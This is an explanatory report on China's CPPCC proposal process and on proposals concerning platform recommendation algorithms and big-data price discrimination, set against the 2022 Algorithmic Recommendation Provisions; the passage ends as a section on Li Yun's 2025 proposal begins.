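# CPPCC proposals on recommendation algorithms and algorithmic pricing in China

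## What a CPPCC proposal is, and what big-data price discrimination is

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's national political advisory body. In 2021, and again from 2024 to 2026, some of its members proposed rules for the algorithms that online platforms use to rank content and set prices. They wanted limits on price discrimination, more transparency, a register of algorithms, and rights that users could exercise against a platform. Regulators were writing rules on the same subjects in those years, most importantly the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions), which took effect on 1 March 2022. Whether the proposals influenced the rules depends on what happens to a proposal after a member submits it.

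### An advisory body beside a legislature

The *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), an English text of the 2018 revision, describes the CPPCC as part of the "united front", the alliance of parties and social groups that the Communist Party leads. The CPPCC's functions are to consult on major policies, exercise "democratic oversight" through comment and criticism, and discuss state affairs. It cannot pass laws or give orders to ministries. Its National Committee includes representatives of the Communist Party and the smaller legal parties, people without a party, mass organisations, ethnic minorities, the various sectors of society, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and returned overseas Chinese, along with individuals invited by name. In practice, professors, company chairmen and opera directors sit alongside officials. Provinces and cities have their own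 committees, so a "CPPCC member" in a news report may hold a national seat or a local one.

The National People's Congress (NPC) makes the laws. The CPPCC stood in for it from 1949 until the first NPC met in 1954. NPC deputies can submit a bill for a new law if a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies propose it together, and a committee of the legislature must then consider the bill and report. *关于第十四届全国人民代表大会第一次会议主席团交付审议的代表提出的议案审议结果的报告* (NPC Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee, 2023) covers 37 bills from that year's session, 32 of which concerned legislation already on the official plan. CPPCC members cannot submit bills. A deputy acting alone can submit only "suggestions", which are much closer to CPPCC proposals because an agency receives them and has to answer. Deputies made 9,160 suggestions at the 2025 session, which went to 211 organisations, according to China Daily's *Lawmakers'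 thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025).

Both bodies hold their full annual sessions in March, which the Chinese press calls the "two sessions" (两会). The timing lets CPPCC members sit in on the NPC and comment on the same documents, but the two bodies differ in standing. When Premier Li Qiang opened the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), he submitted it to the NPC deputies for deliberation and to the CPPCC members for comments.

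### From draft to recorded outcome

A proposal (提案) is a written recommendation. Under the Guizhou CPPCC's rules, which draw on the national ones, proposals may come from individual members, parties, mass organisations, and the CPPCC's own committees and sector groups (*中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例*, 2024). Members usually choose a subject from their own profession. The CPPCC tries to steer them with briefings and lists of suggested topics, and its officials repeatedly say they want fewer and better proposals. *以协商实现治理* (Chen Zhouwang and Zhao Wenjie, 2021), a study of proposals that the Shanghai CPPCC posted on its website between 2012 and 2020, did find that their quality varied by policy field.

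The CPPCC's Proposals Committee then reviews the proposals, and acceptance means only that a proposal is fit to send on. By the evening of 5 March 2026, members and groups had submitted 5,865 proposals to that year's session. The committee accepted 5,005, merged 451 with others and downgraded 409 to "comments and suggestions" (Proposals Committee 2026, *关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告*). Nine in ten of the accepted proposals came from individual members.

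After the session, the proposals go to the agencies responsible for their subjects. In 2026 the CPPCC held its meeting on this work on 30 March. CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026) reports that central government departments handled 4,868 proposals in 2025, or 97.3 per cent of the national total. Proposals on algorithms and prices are likely to go to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees competition, pricing and consumer protection. CPPCC leaders choose a small number of "key proposals", which covered 76 topics in 2025, and press the agencies on them.

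The agency then writes a reply (答复). Almost every proposal gets one; the CPPCC's Standing Committee put the share for 2025 at 99.9 per cent. The most explicit recent text on this step is the Shanghai government's *上海市人民政府办理市人大代表建议和市政协提案办法* (2026), which binds only Shanghai's own agencies. Under these rules, the lead agency has three months to reply and can obtain up to three more. It must talk to the proposer first and should normally reach broad agreement before sending the reply. It marks the outcome on the first page as "resolved or adopted", "planned", or "kept for reference". A member who formally expresses dissatisfaction can trigger a check, after which the city government's general office and the CPPCC's proposals committee decide whether the agency must reply again.

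The agency therefore grades its own response, and the criteria for the top grade are broad. In Shanghai, "resolved or adopted" covers problems the agency has partly solved and advice it has partly taken. It also covers matters on which rules already existed, provided that the agency explains them. The Shanghai market regulator's *对市政协十四届四次会议第1180号提案的答复* (2026), a letter on obstacles to opening a business, carries that grade, though the first measures it lists date from 2023 and 2025, before the session to which the member submitted the proposal. Such broad criteria make a high grade easy to reach. In Yichun, a city in Jiangxi province, agencies gave the top grade to 901 of 1,043 assigned proposals (86.4 per cent), according to Zhang Meiling's *宜春市政协五届一次会议以来共收到提案1489件* (2026).

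Grading also varies from place to place. The Fujian market regulator's *关于省政协十三届四次会议第1350号提案的会办意见* (2026) is marked with a letter, "category B", where Shanghai would use a phrase. The Shenzhen CPPCC's list for 2024 is more informative. It split each proposal into its separate requests and listed what the agency had finished, what was under way, what it had left for the next year and what it had declined, with reasons. A single grade leaves out this detail, so a proposal with five requests can be graded "resolved or adopted" because the agency met the easiest one. The CPPCC's annual list of 100 "outstanding proposals" is not fully independent of the agencies either, since the CPPCC (2026) takes their recommendations into account when it chooses.

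A law that passes soon after a proposal is weak evidence that the proposal influenced it. *建诤言 出实招 聚共识*, a March 2024 newspaper report by Zeng Shiyang, describes how Shi Guilu, a company chairman, proposed a law on access for disabled people. An official from the legislature's drafting office contacted him and explained the work done on such a law in recent years, and the law passed in June 2023. By Shi's own account, the legislators were already at work. A proposal can precede and resemble a rule without the drafters having used it. Showing that they used it requires an official document that names the proposal, or at least proposals on that subject, as something they drew on.

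Aggregate figures do not show much about the effect of CPPCC proposals either. SAMR handled 832 suggestions and proposals in 2022 and introduced 84 policy measures based on them, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator handles 832 suggestions, proposals in 2022* (2023). Both numbers combine NPC and CPPCC items, and the pricing examples that SAMR's deputy head gave were about COVID-19 supplies. GMT8 Press' *Deputy Director Deng Zhiyong of the State Administration for Market Regulation* (2026) gives separate figures for 2025, with 730 items from the NPC and 354 from the CPPCC, though its headline calls all 1,084 "proposals". If the mix in 2022 was similar, about 270 of the 832 came from the CPPCC, but it is not known how many of the 84 measures drew on them.

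### How a platform can vary a price

Big-data price discrimination (大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece the regulars") means using customers' data to charge some of them, typically the loyal ones, more than others for the same thing on the same terms. Wang Xiaoye (2026), in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, a law article on how regulation of such pricing has changed, breaks the practice into steps. The seller collects customers' browsing history, past purchases, social activity and usage habits. It sorts customers into groups by age, sex, region, search terms, lifestyle and probable income. Then it estimates how sensitive each customer is to price, aiming to get close to the "reservation price", the most that person would pay. Without data, a seller can estimate little about a newcomer, which is why regulars are the ones who suspect they pay more.

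The recommendation algorithm, which selects and orders what a user sees, uses the same profile. It predicts how likely the user is to click on or buy each offer, may also factor in what the platform would earn, and puts the highest-scoring offers at the top. Ranking alone can raise what people spend. If a travel app shows expensive hotels first to users it classifies as business travellers, they will tend to pay more even though each room costs the same for everyone.

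Prices also change for reasons unrelated to who the customer is. Airlines charge more as a flight fills up, and everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same fare. Wang calls this dynamic pricing and distinguishes it from personalised pricing, where the price depends on who is looking. A customer who sees only the price on a screen may be unable to tell the two apart.

Suppose two customers look up the same hotel room for the same night on the same travel app at the same moment. Ms Lin sees a price of 400 yuan, while Mr Zhao, who has used the app for years, sees 460. Ms Lin may be a new customer whose price has been reduced by a 60-yuan welcome coupon. A burst of bookings may have just raised the price, and her phone may still show the one from a few seconds ago. Or the app may have added 60 yuan for Mr Zhao because his past behaviour shows that he books late, never compares prices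 and always pays. Only the third explanation is big-data price discrimination, but the customers can't tell from the two prices alone which one is correct.

Mr Zhao could open a new account and check the price again, but the result would not show whether profiling caused the difference. A price of 400 would fit profiling, since the new account has no history, but it would fit the welcome coupon equally well. If he saw 460, demand could have caused the difference, or the app might have recognised his phone. Repeating the search many times would average out some of the changes in demand, but a pricing system could use the repeated searches as a sign of interest. The platform's record of which data went into each price would settle the matter, but customers do not have it.

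In a 2019 survey by the Beijing Consumers Association, 88.32 per cent of respondents thought big-data price discrimination was common and 56.92 per cent said it had happened to them, as Hou Jianbin reported in *大数据杀熟消费者维权难 算法应用不公该如何规制*. These figures carry limited weight because they record what consumers suspect. Measured evidence from elsewhere is thinner and suggests the practice is less common. Britain's competition authority told the OECD in 2018 that only 6 per cent of the prices it checked differed between users, by less than 1.6 per cent on average. That test is now old, and Wang, who cites it, notes that it covered few markets and varied only one customer characteristic at a time.

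### Who gains and who loses

Economists have a serious argument for letting prices differ, which the hotel example can illustrate. Suppose providing a room costs 300 yuan, and three travellers would pay at most 460, 400 and 340. If the hotel must set one price, its best choice is 400, at which two travellers book and it makes a profit of 200. (It would make 160 at a price of 460, and 120 at 340.) If it can instead charge each traveller the most they would pay, the third can also afford a room, and the hotel's profit rises to 160 + 100 + 40 = 300. The total gain to the hotel and its customers rises from 260 to 300.

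But the first traveller used to keep 60 yuan, the difference between the 460 she would have paid and the 400 she did pay. Economists call this consumer surplus, and in the second case the hotel takes all of it. This is "first-degree" price discrimination, the extreme form. Quantity discounts (second-degree) and student or pensioner fares (third-degree) are milder, common and mostly lawful. Real algorithms estimate imperfectly what each customer would pay, so some customers may be better off. Wang reports an estimate by the Chicago economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra that more than 60 per cent of consumers would pay less under personalised prices than under a single one.

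Dubé and Misra also ran a trial with ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site that charged every employer 99 dollars a month in 2015. The site showed new customers random prices between 19 and 399 dollars, learned from their responses, and then set prices between 249 and 399 dollars by type of customer. In Wang's account, revenue in the second month was 84 per cent higher than under the old flat price. Every new price was at least two and a half times the old one, so much of the gain may have come from charging more, with personalisation adding the rest. Even at 199 dollars the site lost about a quarter of its customers, so the trial is poor evidence that personalised pricing widens access. ZipRecruiter settled on price tiers rather than individual prices, partly because it feared competitors and customers' resentment.

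Wang objects on legal grounds. When a museum announces a discount for pensioners, anyone can see who benefits and why, but if an algorithm sets discounts in secret, nobody can check whether the poor benefit at all. Wang also argues that personalised pricing is unfair to buyers because it is based on their ability to pay, whereas China's Price Law ties prices to costs and to supply and demand. Buyers are also entitled to equal treatment with one another, and Wang argues that even if 60 per cent do pay less, the other 40 per cent will feel cheated. Finally, if every seller knows the most a customer will pay, shopping around becomes pointless and firms are no longer under pressure to compete on cost and quality.

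The secrecy argument is the strongest of these, and it supports disclosure more than prohibition. Mr Zhao could refuse a price openly marked as set for him. Wang argues that the law should generally forbid the practice, but concludes by asking for transparency, explainable procedures and a fair benchmark. The argument about competition depends on how many sellers personalise prices and how well they do it, which nobody has measured in China. Chinese legal scholars are divided, and some accept that poorer buyers may gain. Wang considers antitrust law a poor fit because it covers only dominant firms, although SAMR used it in its January 2026 investigation of the travel platform Ctrip.

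### The complaints of January 2021

Consumers had aired these grievances publicly before CPPCC members took them up in 2021. On 7 January that year, the government-backed China Consumers Association held a symposium and released a 14-point document accusing platforms of "bullying" customers with algorithms, according to Caixin's *Pushback Against China Tech Giants Grows With Accusation of Algorithmic ‘Bullying’* (2021). The document had no legal force.

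The association objected to prices that differed by region or rose after repeated visits to a page, and to promotions too complicated for buyers to work out the real cost. It also complained, according to Hou's report, that people mistook personalised recommendations for what everyone saw, that platforms inflated good reviews and buried bad ones, that nobody could tell how "best of" rankings were compiled, and that games concealed the true odds of their prize draws.

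The association wanted a state body for algorithm ethics, with power to investigate, and identical search results available to every user ahead of the personalised ones. In a dispute, the company would have to hand its algorithm and data to regulators, courts or third-party institutions. The association also asked lawmakers to reverse the burden of proof, so that the platform, rather than Mr Zhao, would have to explain why he saw 460 yuan and show that the reason was lawful.

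Lawyers who spoke to Caixin thought the document might hint at what regulators were considering, and several expected the CAC or another ministry to publish draft rules on algorithms before the end of the year. A draft of the Personal Information Protection Law, then before the legislature, already required automated decisions to be transparent and fair. Most of these remedies had already appeared in newspapers by the time the CPPCC met in March 2021.

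## The 2021 proposals and the 2022 Provisions

### What members asked for before the draft

When the CPPCC met in March 2021, its members talked more about data than about algorithms. The day before the session opened, spokesman Guo Weimin told reporters that many members wanted stronger protection of personal information and tougher punishment for those who infringe it, according to China Daily's *CPPCC members call for stronger protection of personal information* (2021).

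Tan Jianfeng, who heads Shanghai's information security trade association, made one of the most specific proposals. It asked for strict rules on what internet companies may collect and for measures against "data monopoly", as Ren Qinqin (2021) reported in *严管互联网企业信息采集*. Tan believed that telephone fraud works because leaked data lets the caller tell a story the victim will believe. In a group discussion, he argued that companies should not collect faces, fingerprints and DNA at will, and that the state should collect them where necessary.

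Six CPPCC members, including physicist Cai Xiaohong, jointly asked for closer supervision of facial recognition, according to Global Times' *Six CPPCC members jointly call for stronger facial recognition supervision in China* (2021). China Trade News (2021) reported that Wang Jiguang, a Chongqing CPPCC official who also held a national seat, wanted a regulation covering data from collection to analysis. The China Association for Promoting Democracy, one of the smaller legal parties, took up AI and user data. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had asked the government to focus on AI ethics in 2019, according to Caixin Global (2019). Global Times' *Internet giants urge data sharing, security before two sessions* (2021) reported his 2021 proposal that platforms share more of their data. This would probably also have helped Baidu's search engine.

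None of these requests concerns how platforms set prices. No known CPPCC proposal from before the August 2021 draft mentions big-data price discrimination, and no ministry reply to such a proposal is known. One may well exist, since members and groups submitted 5,913 proposals to the 2021 session alone. The clearest known call that March to regulate such pricing came from Yang Song, an NPC deputy rather than a CPPCC member, who wanted the Anti-Monopoly Law to cover it, according to Bian Wenfeng's (2021) collection of ideas from the two sessions.

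CPPCC members came closest to addressing algorithms when they discussed delivery riders, whose routes, deadlines and pay depend on a platform's software. In March 2021, NPC deputies and CPPCC members called for clearer platform responsibilities towards such workers, according to Xinhua's *'Two sessions' hot topic leads to better protection of workers' rights* (2022). China Daily (2021) reported that on 15 July the CPPCC National Committee held a briefing on the rights of couriers and riders.

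### The Personal Information Protection Law

The legislature dealt with prices before the CAC published its own draft. The Personal Information Protection Law had its third reading on 17 August 2021, passed on 20 August and took effect on 1 November. Article 24 covers "automated decisions", in which a program analyses a person's habits, interests or finances and makes a decision based on that analysis. Such decisions must be transparent and fair, and companies may not use them to give people unreasonably different prices or other terms of trade.

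Companies that use automated decisions to push information or advertising must also offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, according to Xinhua's *Draft law proposes banning big data-enabled price discrimination* (2021). People can demand an explanation of any decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can refuse one made by software alone.

In *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (2025), Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu treat the pricing clause as the central legal rule against big-data price discrimination, but note that consumers have very rarely won in court. In *算法透明层次论* (2023), An Jincheng finds that the duties of transparency and explanation are too general and leave key questions open.

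The CAC published its draft Provisions on 27 August, a week after the law passed, and took comments until 26 September. On 17 September, the CAC and eight other departments announced a plan to build a full system of algorithm governance within about three years. The CAC approved the final text on 16 November. The heads of the CAC, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and SAMR signed the order on 31 December, and the four bodies published it on 4 January 2022. The Provisions took effect on 1 March.

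### What users can demand

The Provisions apply to online services in mainland China that use algorithms to generate content, make personalised recommendations, rank, filter search results or dispatch work (Article 2). DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) is an English translation. A provider must tell users clearly that it uses such an algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms "in a suitable manner" (Article 16), but it need not publish code. The hotel app that showed Mr Zhao 460 yuan might therefore have to disclose that it uses booking history, but probably not how much weight it gives to his habit of booking late.

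Article 17 sets out three further duties:

- The provider must offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If the user switches them off, the provider must stop at once.
- Users must be able to choose or delete the tags, such as "business traveller", with which the algorithm targets them.
- If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it and bear liability "according to the law".

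Helen Toner of Georgetown University doubted the value of the tags when the draft appeared. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), she pointed out that explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, chooses videos. Which videos a person watches, and for how long, matters at least as much, and a list of thousands of viewing times would tell the user little. She also thought the right to an explanation would be hard to enforce, because methods for explaining algorithms were immature. Mr Zhao faces a more basic obstacle, because a platform could argue that 60 yuan on a hotel room is not a "major influence".

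Switching off personalisation is simpler but has its own problems. Xiong Jie, an IT professional, tried it on the shopping app Taobao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and described the results in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* (2022), a translation of his article. He needed some time to find the switches in several major apps, even though he was looking for them. After he turned off personalisation on Zhihu, its "Select" page showed him no more than three new items a day, repeated old ones, and never included anything from the site's most popular list. He suspected that the company was deliberately making the unpersonalised version worse.

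This was one man's rough count on one site, and a poor default feed could also have caused what he saw. His complaint about hidden switches is stronger because it does not depend on the company's motives. He suggested requiring platforms to ask permission before personalising anything. Toner doubted that many people would switch recommendations off anyway, since they are much of what makes an app like Douyin enjoyable. Article 17 also does not require platforms to give users who switch them off the same price as everyone else.

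Article 21 bars providers that sell to consumers from using algorithms to apply unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on consumers' preferences, trading habits or similar characteristics. If the app charged Mr Zhao 60 yuan more because he never compares prices, the article would seem to apply. Ms Lin's welcome coupon is harder to classify, because the Provisions do not define "unreasonable".

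Zheng Lei of Fudan University raised the same difficulty about the wider set of rules in *“大数据杀熟”仍存 破除“隐蔽性”是难题* (2021), a newspaper report published two weeks before the draft. He asked how long someone counts as a new customer and what counts as a random offer.

The same report describes a Fudan team's study of ride-hailing, which found that iPhone users were three times as likely as others to end up in a more expensive class of car and that their average discount was about half as large. The difference might come from the platforms' algorithms or from iPhone users' own choices, and Article 21 would apply only to differences caused by the algorithms. In January 2021, the China Consumers Association had asked that platforms be required to prove that their reasons for a price were lawful, but the Provisions do not require this.

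Other articles protect particular groups. Platforms may not push content that could lead minors into unsafe behaviour or internet addiction (Article 18). They must consider older people's needs in travel, medical care and shopping, and monitor for fraud that targets them (Article 19). Companies that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that allocate orders, pay, hours, rewards and penalties (Article 20). Article 22 requires an accessible complaints channel with a stated time limit for responses.

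### Filing an algorithm

Providers of recommendation services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities" must register their algorithms with the CAC (Article 24), a process called algorithm filing (算法备案). The Provisions do not define either phrase. Liu Tianlong (2025) notes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a law article on the filing duty, that companies have to look to an older CAC rule on security assessments. That rule lists forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live-streaming and similar services, plus anything else that gives the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people to act.

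The test therefore depends on a service's capacity to influence opinion, and setting prices does not trigger it. A booking app that personalised every price but did not let users post might not have to file.

A provider that does have to file goes through these steps:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, it enters its name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish in the CAC's online system.
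2. The national or provincial cyberspace office has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it must register the algorithm, issue a number and publish the filing. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and give its reasons (Article 25).
3. The provider displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information (Article 26).
4. It reports any change within 10 working days and cancels the filing within 20 working days of ending the service.

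The public can look up the type of algorithm, the company responsible, the filing number and a description of the basic principles. Liu's main complaint is that these entries contain little useful information. The Provisions do not list what a provider must publish from its filing, so each company largely decides for itself, and companies that regard their algorithms as trade secrets have an incentive to keep the description vague. The office also checks only whether the papers are complete, not whether the algorithm is safe or fair. The forms require much the same information for a harmless algorithm as for a risky one.

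Legal scholars also disagree about what filing is. Some treat it as a licence in disguise, others as official confirmation, and others as simple notification. Liu argues that it is a "factual act", in which the state collects information without changing anyone's rights. He rejects the licence view partly because an entry barrier would hold back technology. Yet he also proposes strict review and approval in advance, which would create such a barrier. The Provisions fit the "factual act" view better, since a company files after its service has started.

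His proposals for publication seem more workable. He would have the CAC sort algorithms by risk, define what companies may keep secret, and let the public report problems through the filing system.

### From draft to final text

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) includes the Chinese text of the draft, so readers can compare it with the final version. The pricing rule hardly changed, but several other user protections became weaker.

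| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | CAC alone | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry and SAMR |
| Discriminatory or biased user tags | Banned (Art. 10) | No such ban |
| Transparent, explainable ranking rules | Required (Art. 12) | Encouraged (Art. 12) |
| Explanations | Users who believe an algorithm has a major effect on them may demand an explanation and a remedy (Art. 15) | Provider must explain and bear liability "according to the law" (Art. 17) |
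| User tags | Users may choose, revise or delete them (Art. 15) | Users may choose or delete them (Art. 17) |
| Competition | Bans favouring the platform's own services and other unfair competition (Art. 13) | Bans unreasonable restrictions on rivals, monopolistic acts and unfair competition (Art. 15) |
| Fake news made by algorithms | No separate article | Banned (Art. 13) |
| Older users | No separate article | Protected (Art. 19) |
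| Activity logs | Kept for at least six months (Art. 23) | Kept "according to the law" (Art. 28) |
| Reporting changes to a filing | 5 working days | 10 working days |
| Fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

A legal commentary translated by CSIS defends deleting the ban on discriminatory tags, arguing that the wording was too broad and elastic to apply. That may be true, but apps tag users before they set prices for them. Under the final text, an app may label Mr Zhao as someone who never compares prices, and it breaks Article 21 only if it then uses the label to treat him unreasonably. The change to explanations probably matters less, because Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law still gives individuals the right to ask for them.

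The fines were low in both the draft and the final Provisions. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University explained in DigiChina's discussion of the draft that, since 1996, Chinese law had barred ministries from setting fines above 30,000 yuan for business-related breaches of their own rules. He expected the limit to rise, and the final maximum was more than three times as high. Regulators first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem. They can fine the company and suspend its information updates only if it refuses or the case is serious (Article 31).

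Article 31 covers the duties of notice, switching off, tags, explanation, complaints and filing. The final version is stricter on switching off and explanation, which carried no fine in the draft.

The pricing article has no penalty of its own. Article 32 requires regulators to enforce it, along with the articles on minors, older people and workers, under other laws and rules. Whether a company faces a serious penalty for its prices therefore depends on those laws and rules. Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in grave cases.

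In July 2021, SAMR had also proposed fines of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of sales for companies that use data to predict what customers will pay and charge them differently, according to TechNode (2021). For a company with sales of 10 billion yuan, the fine would be 10 to 50 million yuan, at least a hundred times the highest fine in the Provisions.

### Did the proposals shape the Provisions?

All the proposals described above came before the Provisions, but few resemble them. Tan wanted limits on collecting data, whereas the Provisions mainly regulate what platforms do with it afterwards. Article 7 requires companies to have systems for data security and personal information protection, but this is only a weak match for Tan's proposal. The ban on monopolistic acts does not mention data, and the Provisions do not mention facial recognition. Li called for attention to AI ethics, and the final Article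 7 requires ethics review, but his request was so general that almost any ethics rule would match it.

The proposals match the Provisions more closely on delivery workers. CPPCC members asked for clearer platform responsibilities in March 2021, and Article 20 sets some out. But the issue was already prominent. In 2020 a magazine article, "Delivery Riders, Stuck in the System", had described how delivery algorithms put riders in danger, and the public reaction led the delivery company Meituan to loosen its deadlines. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces the influence on the regulations to the workers themselves.

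On 26 July 2021 SAMR and six other departments issued guidelines that barred platforms from assessing riders by the strictest algorithm, as Mo (2021) reported in *Policy Digest*. The guidelines came only 11 days after the CPPCC's briefing on riders, so the briefing probably did not prompt them, though CPPCC members may have added to existing pressure.

The pricing rule in Article 21 of the Provisions has even stronger possible sources besides the CPPCC proposals. Before the March 2021 session, the culture and tourism ministry had banned online travel companies from using pricing algorithms for big-data price discrimination, in August 2020, and antitrust guidelines of 7 February 2021 had covered unequal treatment by dominant platforms. Article 21 also closely follows the wording of the Personal Information Protection Law, which the CAC cites as one of the legal bases of the Provisions.

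Consumer groups' complaints had been more specific than the known CPPCC proposals. On 15 March 2021, Jin Minyi and Fang Hao (2021) reported on the China Consumers Association's earlier complaints about algorithmic pricing. A draft local law released in Shenzhen in June proposed fines of up to 50 million yuan for such pricing, according to Yicai Global's *Shenzhen Mulls Fining Platforms That Use Big Data to Manipulate Prices*.

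The CAC also had aims that none of these groups had pushed for. Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" (Article 6), and present approved content on front pages and trending lists (Article 11). Global Times' *China's cyberspace regulator solicits public opinion on algorithm management* (2021) linked the draft to the regulator's campaigns against platform abuses and celebrity fan culture. Creemers saw it as the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control how platforms present and prioritise content, beyond deciding what to remove. These concerns explain the filing test's focus on public opinion better than any known proposal does.

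No known official document credits a CPPCC proposal with a part in the Provisions. The CAC's explanation of the text, quoted in the CSIS commentary, lists algorithmic discrimination, big-data price discrimination and induced addiction as reasons for the Provisions. On the Personal Information Protection Law, a spokesperson for the legislature referred to people's strong feelings about profiling and unfair prices, according to South China Morning Post's *China set to pass new law to protect ‘legitimate rights’*. Article 1 of the Provisions lists only laws and regulations as their basis, but this is weak evidence that CPPCC proposals played no part, since such clauses state legal authority and do not usually record who proposed the rules.

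Xinhua's 2022 article on platform workers comes closest to crediting CPPCC proposals. It presents better protection for these workers as an example of swift action on a topic raised at the two sessions. But it is a news report that groups CPPCC members with NPC deputies and covers labour policy in general. Government files may contain better evidence. Agencies answer nearly every proposal, so if a CPPCC member asked for a rule like Article 21 before August 2021, the CAC or SAMR probably wrote a reply.

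## The proposals of 2024 to 2026

There is no known national CPPCC proposal from 2022 or 2023 on how platforms rank content or set prices, though some may exist. The closest examples from those years concern other subjects. Zhu Shan, a lawyer and CPPCC member from Guizhou, was still working on big-data legislation in early 2022. He had submitted three proposals and a written statement on it in 2021, and government departments had replied, according to eGuizhou's *CPPCC member advises Guizhou's digital economy* (2022). In May 2022 the CPPCC held a special meeting on the digital economy, where Vice-Premier Liu He spoke in favour of platform companies and their stock market listings (DigiChina's *Liu He*, 2022).

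According to Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊), Huang Chao, an NPC deputy rather than a CPPCC member, suggested in 2023 that delivery platforms cut the commission per order once a rider had taken a certain number of orders in a day, to discourage overwork.

### Zhang Yi on rules that are hard to enforce

Zhang Yi, a senior partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, brought a proposal on governing AI algorithms to the March 2024 session. The Provisions had been in force for two years by then, and he complained that rules of this kind did not work well. Chen Jialin and Tu Yu set out his argument in *尽快出台《人工智能法》* (2024), a report in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News. The report mentions algorithmic discrimination but no specific measure on prices.

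Zhang thought the legal rank of the existing rules on algorithms was too low. In China the legislature passes laws, the State Council issues regulations beneath them, and ministries issue rules beneath those. The Provisions are ministry rules, which is one reason their fines are low. The criticism is fair for the duties on notice, tags and filing. It is weaker for prices, because the Personal Information Protection Law already bans unreasonable price differences. That is a law passed by the legislature, yet consumers rarely win cases under it.

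He also objected that the rules place duties on a "service provider" without distinguishing between the company that develops a model, the platform that operates it and the firm that provides technical support. If the hotel app that showed Mr Zhao 460 yuan had rented its pricing software from one company and bought customer profiles from another, each of the three could blame the others. Dividing the duties would help a regulator find the company at fault, but it could make things worse for Mr Zhao, who at present can at least complain to the app he used.

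Zhang found that victims struggle to understand what an algorithm did to them and to gather evidence, and that officials struggle to establish that any harm occurred. China also has no single regulator for algorithms. Several departments supervise separate fields, so two may claim the same case or none may take it.

### What his remedies would add

Zhang mainly asked for an AI law. It would state the principles common to all algorithms, and separate regulations would cover particular technologies and uses according to their risk. The legislature could set heavier penalties than a ministry can, and could specify the responsibilities of developers, operators and technical supporters.

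Many others agreed with him. By 2024 scholars had published at least two model drafts, and most academics in the field favoured legislation but disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules, according to the editors' note to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* by Yang Jianjun and colleagues (2024). Lü Hongbing, another lawyer in the CPPCC, took up legislation on generative AI in March 2025, as Global Times' *It's imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025) reported. By then Zhang was stressing security, and told China Daily that hacked AI systems could endanger personal information, public order and national security.

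His ideas on disclosure are more specific. Platforms would explain their rules with examples and flow charts that an ordinary person can follow. The Provisions already require platforms to publish an algorithm's basic principles "in a suitable manner", and Zhang would add a standard for what counts as suitable. The hotel app might have to show a chart with a branch where customers who usually book late see fewer discounts. Mr Zhao would learn that his booking habits affect the discounts he sees, which he could not learn from a paragraph about "optimising the user experience". He would still not learn why he saw 460 yuan on a particular night. A flow chart of a model that uses hundreds of signals would also have to leave most of them out.

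Zhang also wanted a conspicuous "one-click" button for switching recommendations off. Users have had the right to switch them off since March 2022, so he was asking only about where the switch goes, but its placement still matters a good deal. In *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”* (2026), the science communication researchers Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie describe the tools that platforms have added for widening or adjusting a feed. Platforms generally put these tools deep in the settings menu and hardly ever advertise them, and few people use them. Those who do soon find the feed narrowing again unless they respond eagerly to the new material at once. The researchers give no usage figures, and these tools are not the same as the off switch, but their account is consistent with Xiong Jie's search for the switches in 2022.

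The remaining three remedies concern regulators more than users:

- **Risk tiers.** Regulators would sort algorithms by the harm they could do and supervise the dangerous ones more closely. Article 23 of the Provisions already calls for grading by such things as influence on public opinion and number of users. Zhang's version would extend the idea to AI in general and could, if the tiers counted financial harm, catch a pricing system that the filing duty misses.
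- **Regulatory sandboxes.** A company tries out a new system on a limited scale while the regulator watches, often with some rules relaxed. The Provisions have nothing like this. A travel platform could test personalised discounts on 10,000 volunteers and let officials compare what each was charged. Sandboxes teach regulators about new products, but they do little about a pricing system that has been running for years.
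- **Joint supervision.** Departments would coordinate more closely with one another and with their local offices. This falls short of Zhang's own diagnosis. He complained that no single body regulates algorithms, then asked for better cooperation among the existing ones, and the Provisions already involve four of them.

### Li Yun on ranking and public opinion

A year later, Li Yun submitted a quite different case for changing recommendation algorithms. She is the Party secretary and president of Shanghai United Media Group, which publishes Xinmin Evening News. Tu Yu and Chen Jialin reported her ideas in that newspaper (*实现正能量与大流量同频共振*, 2025).

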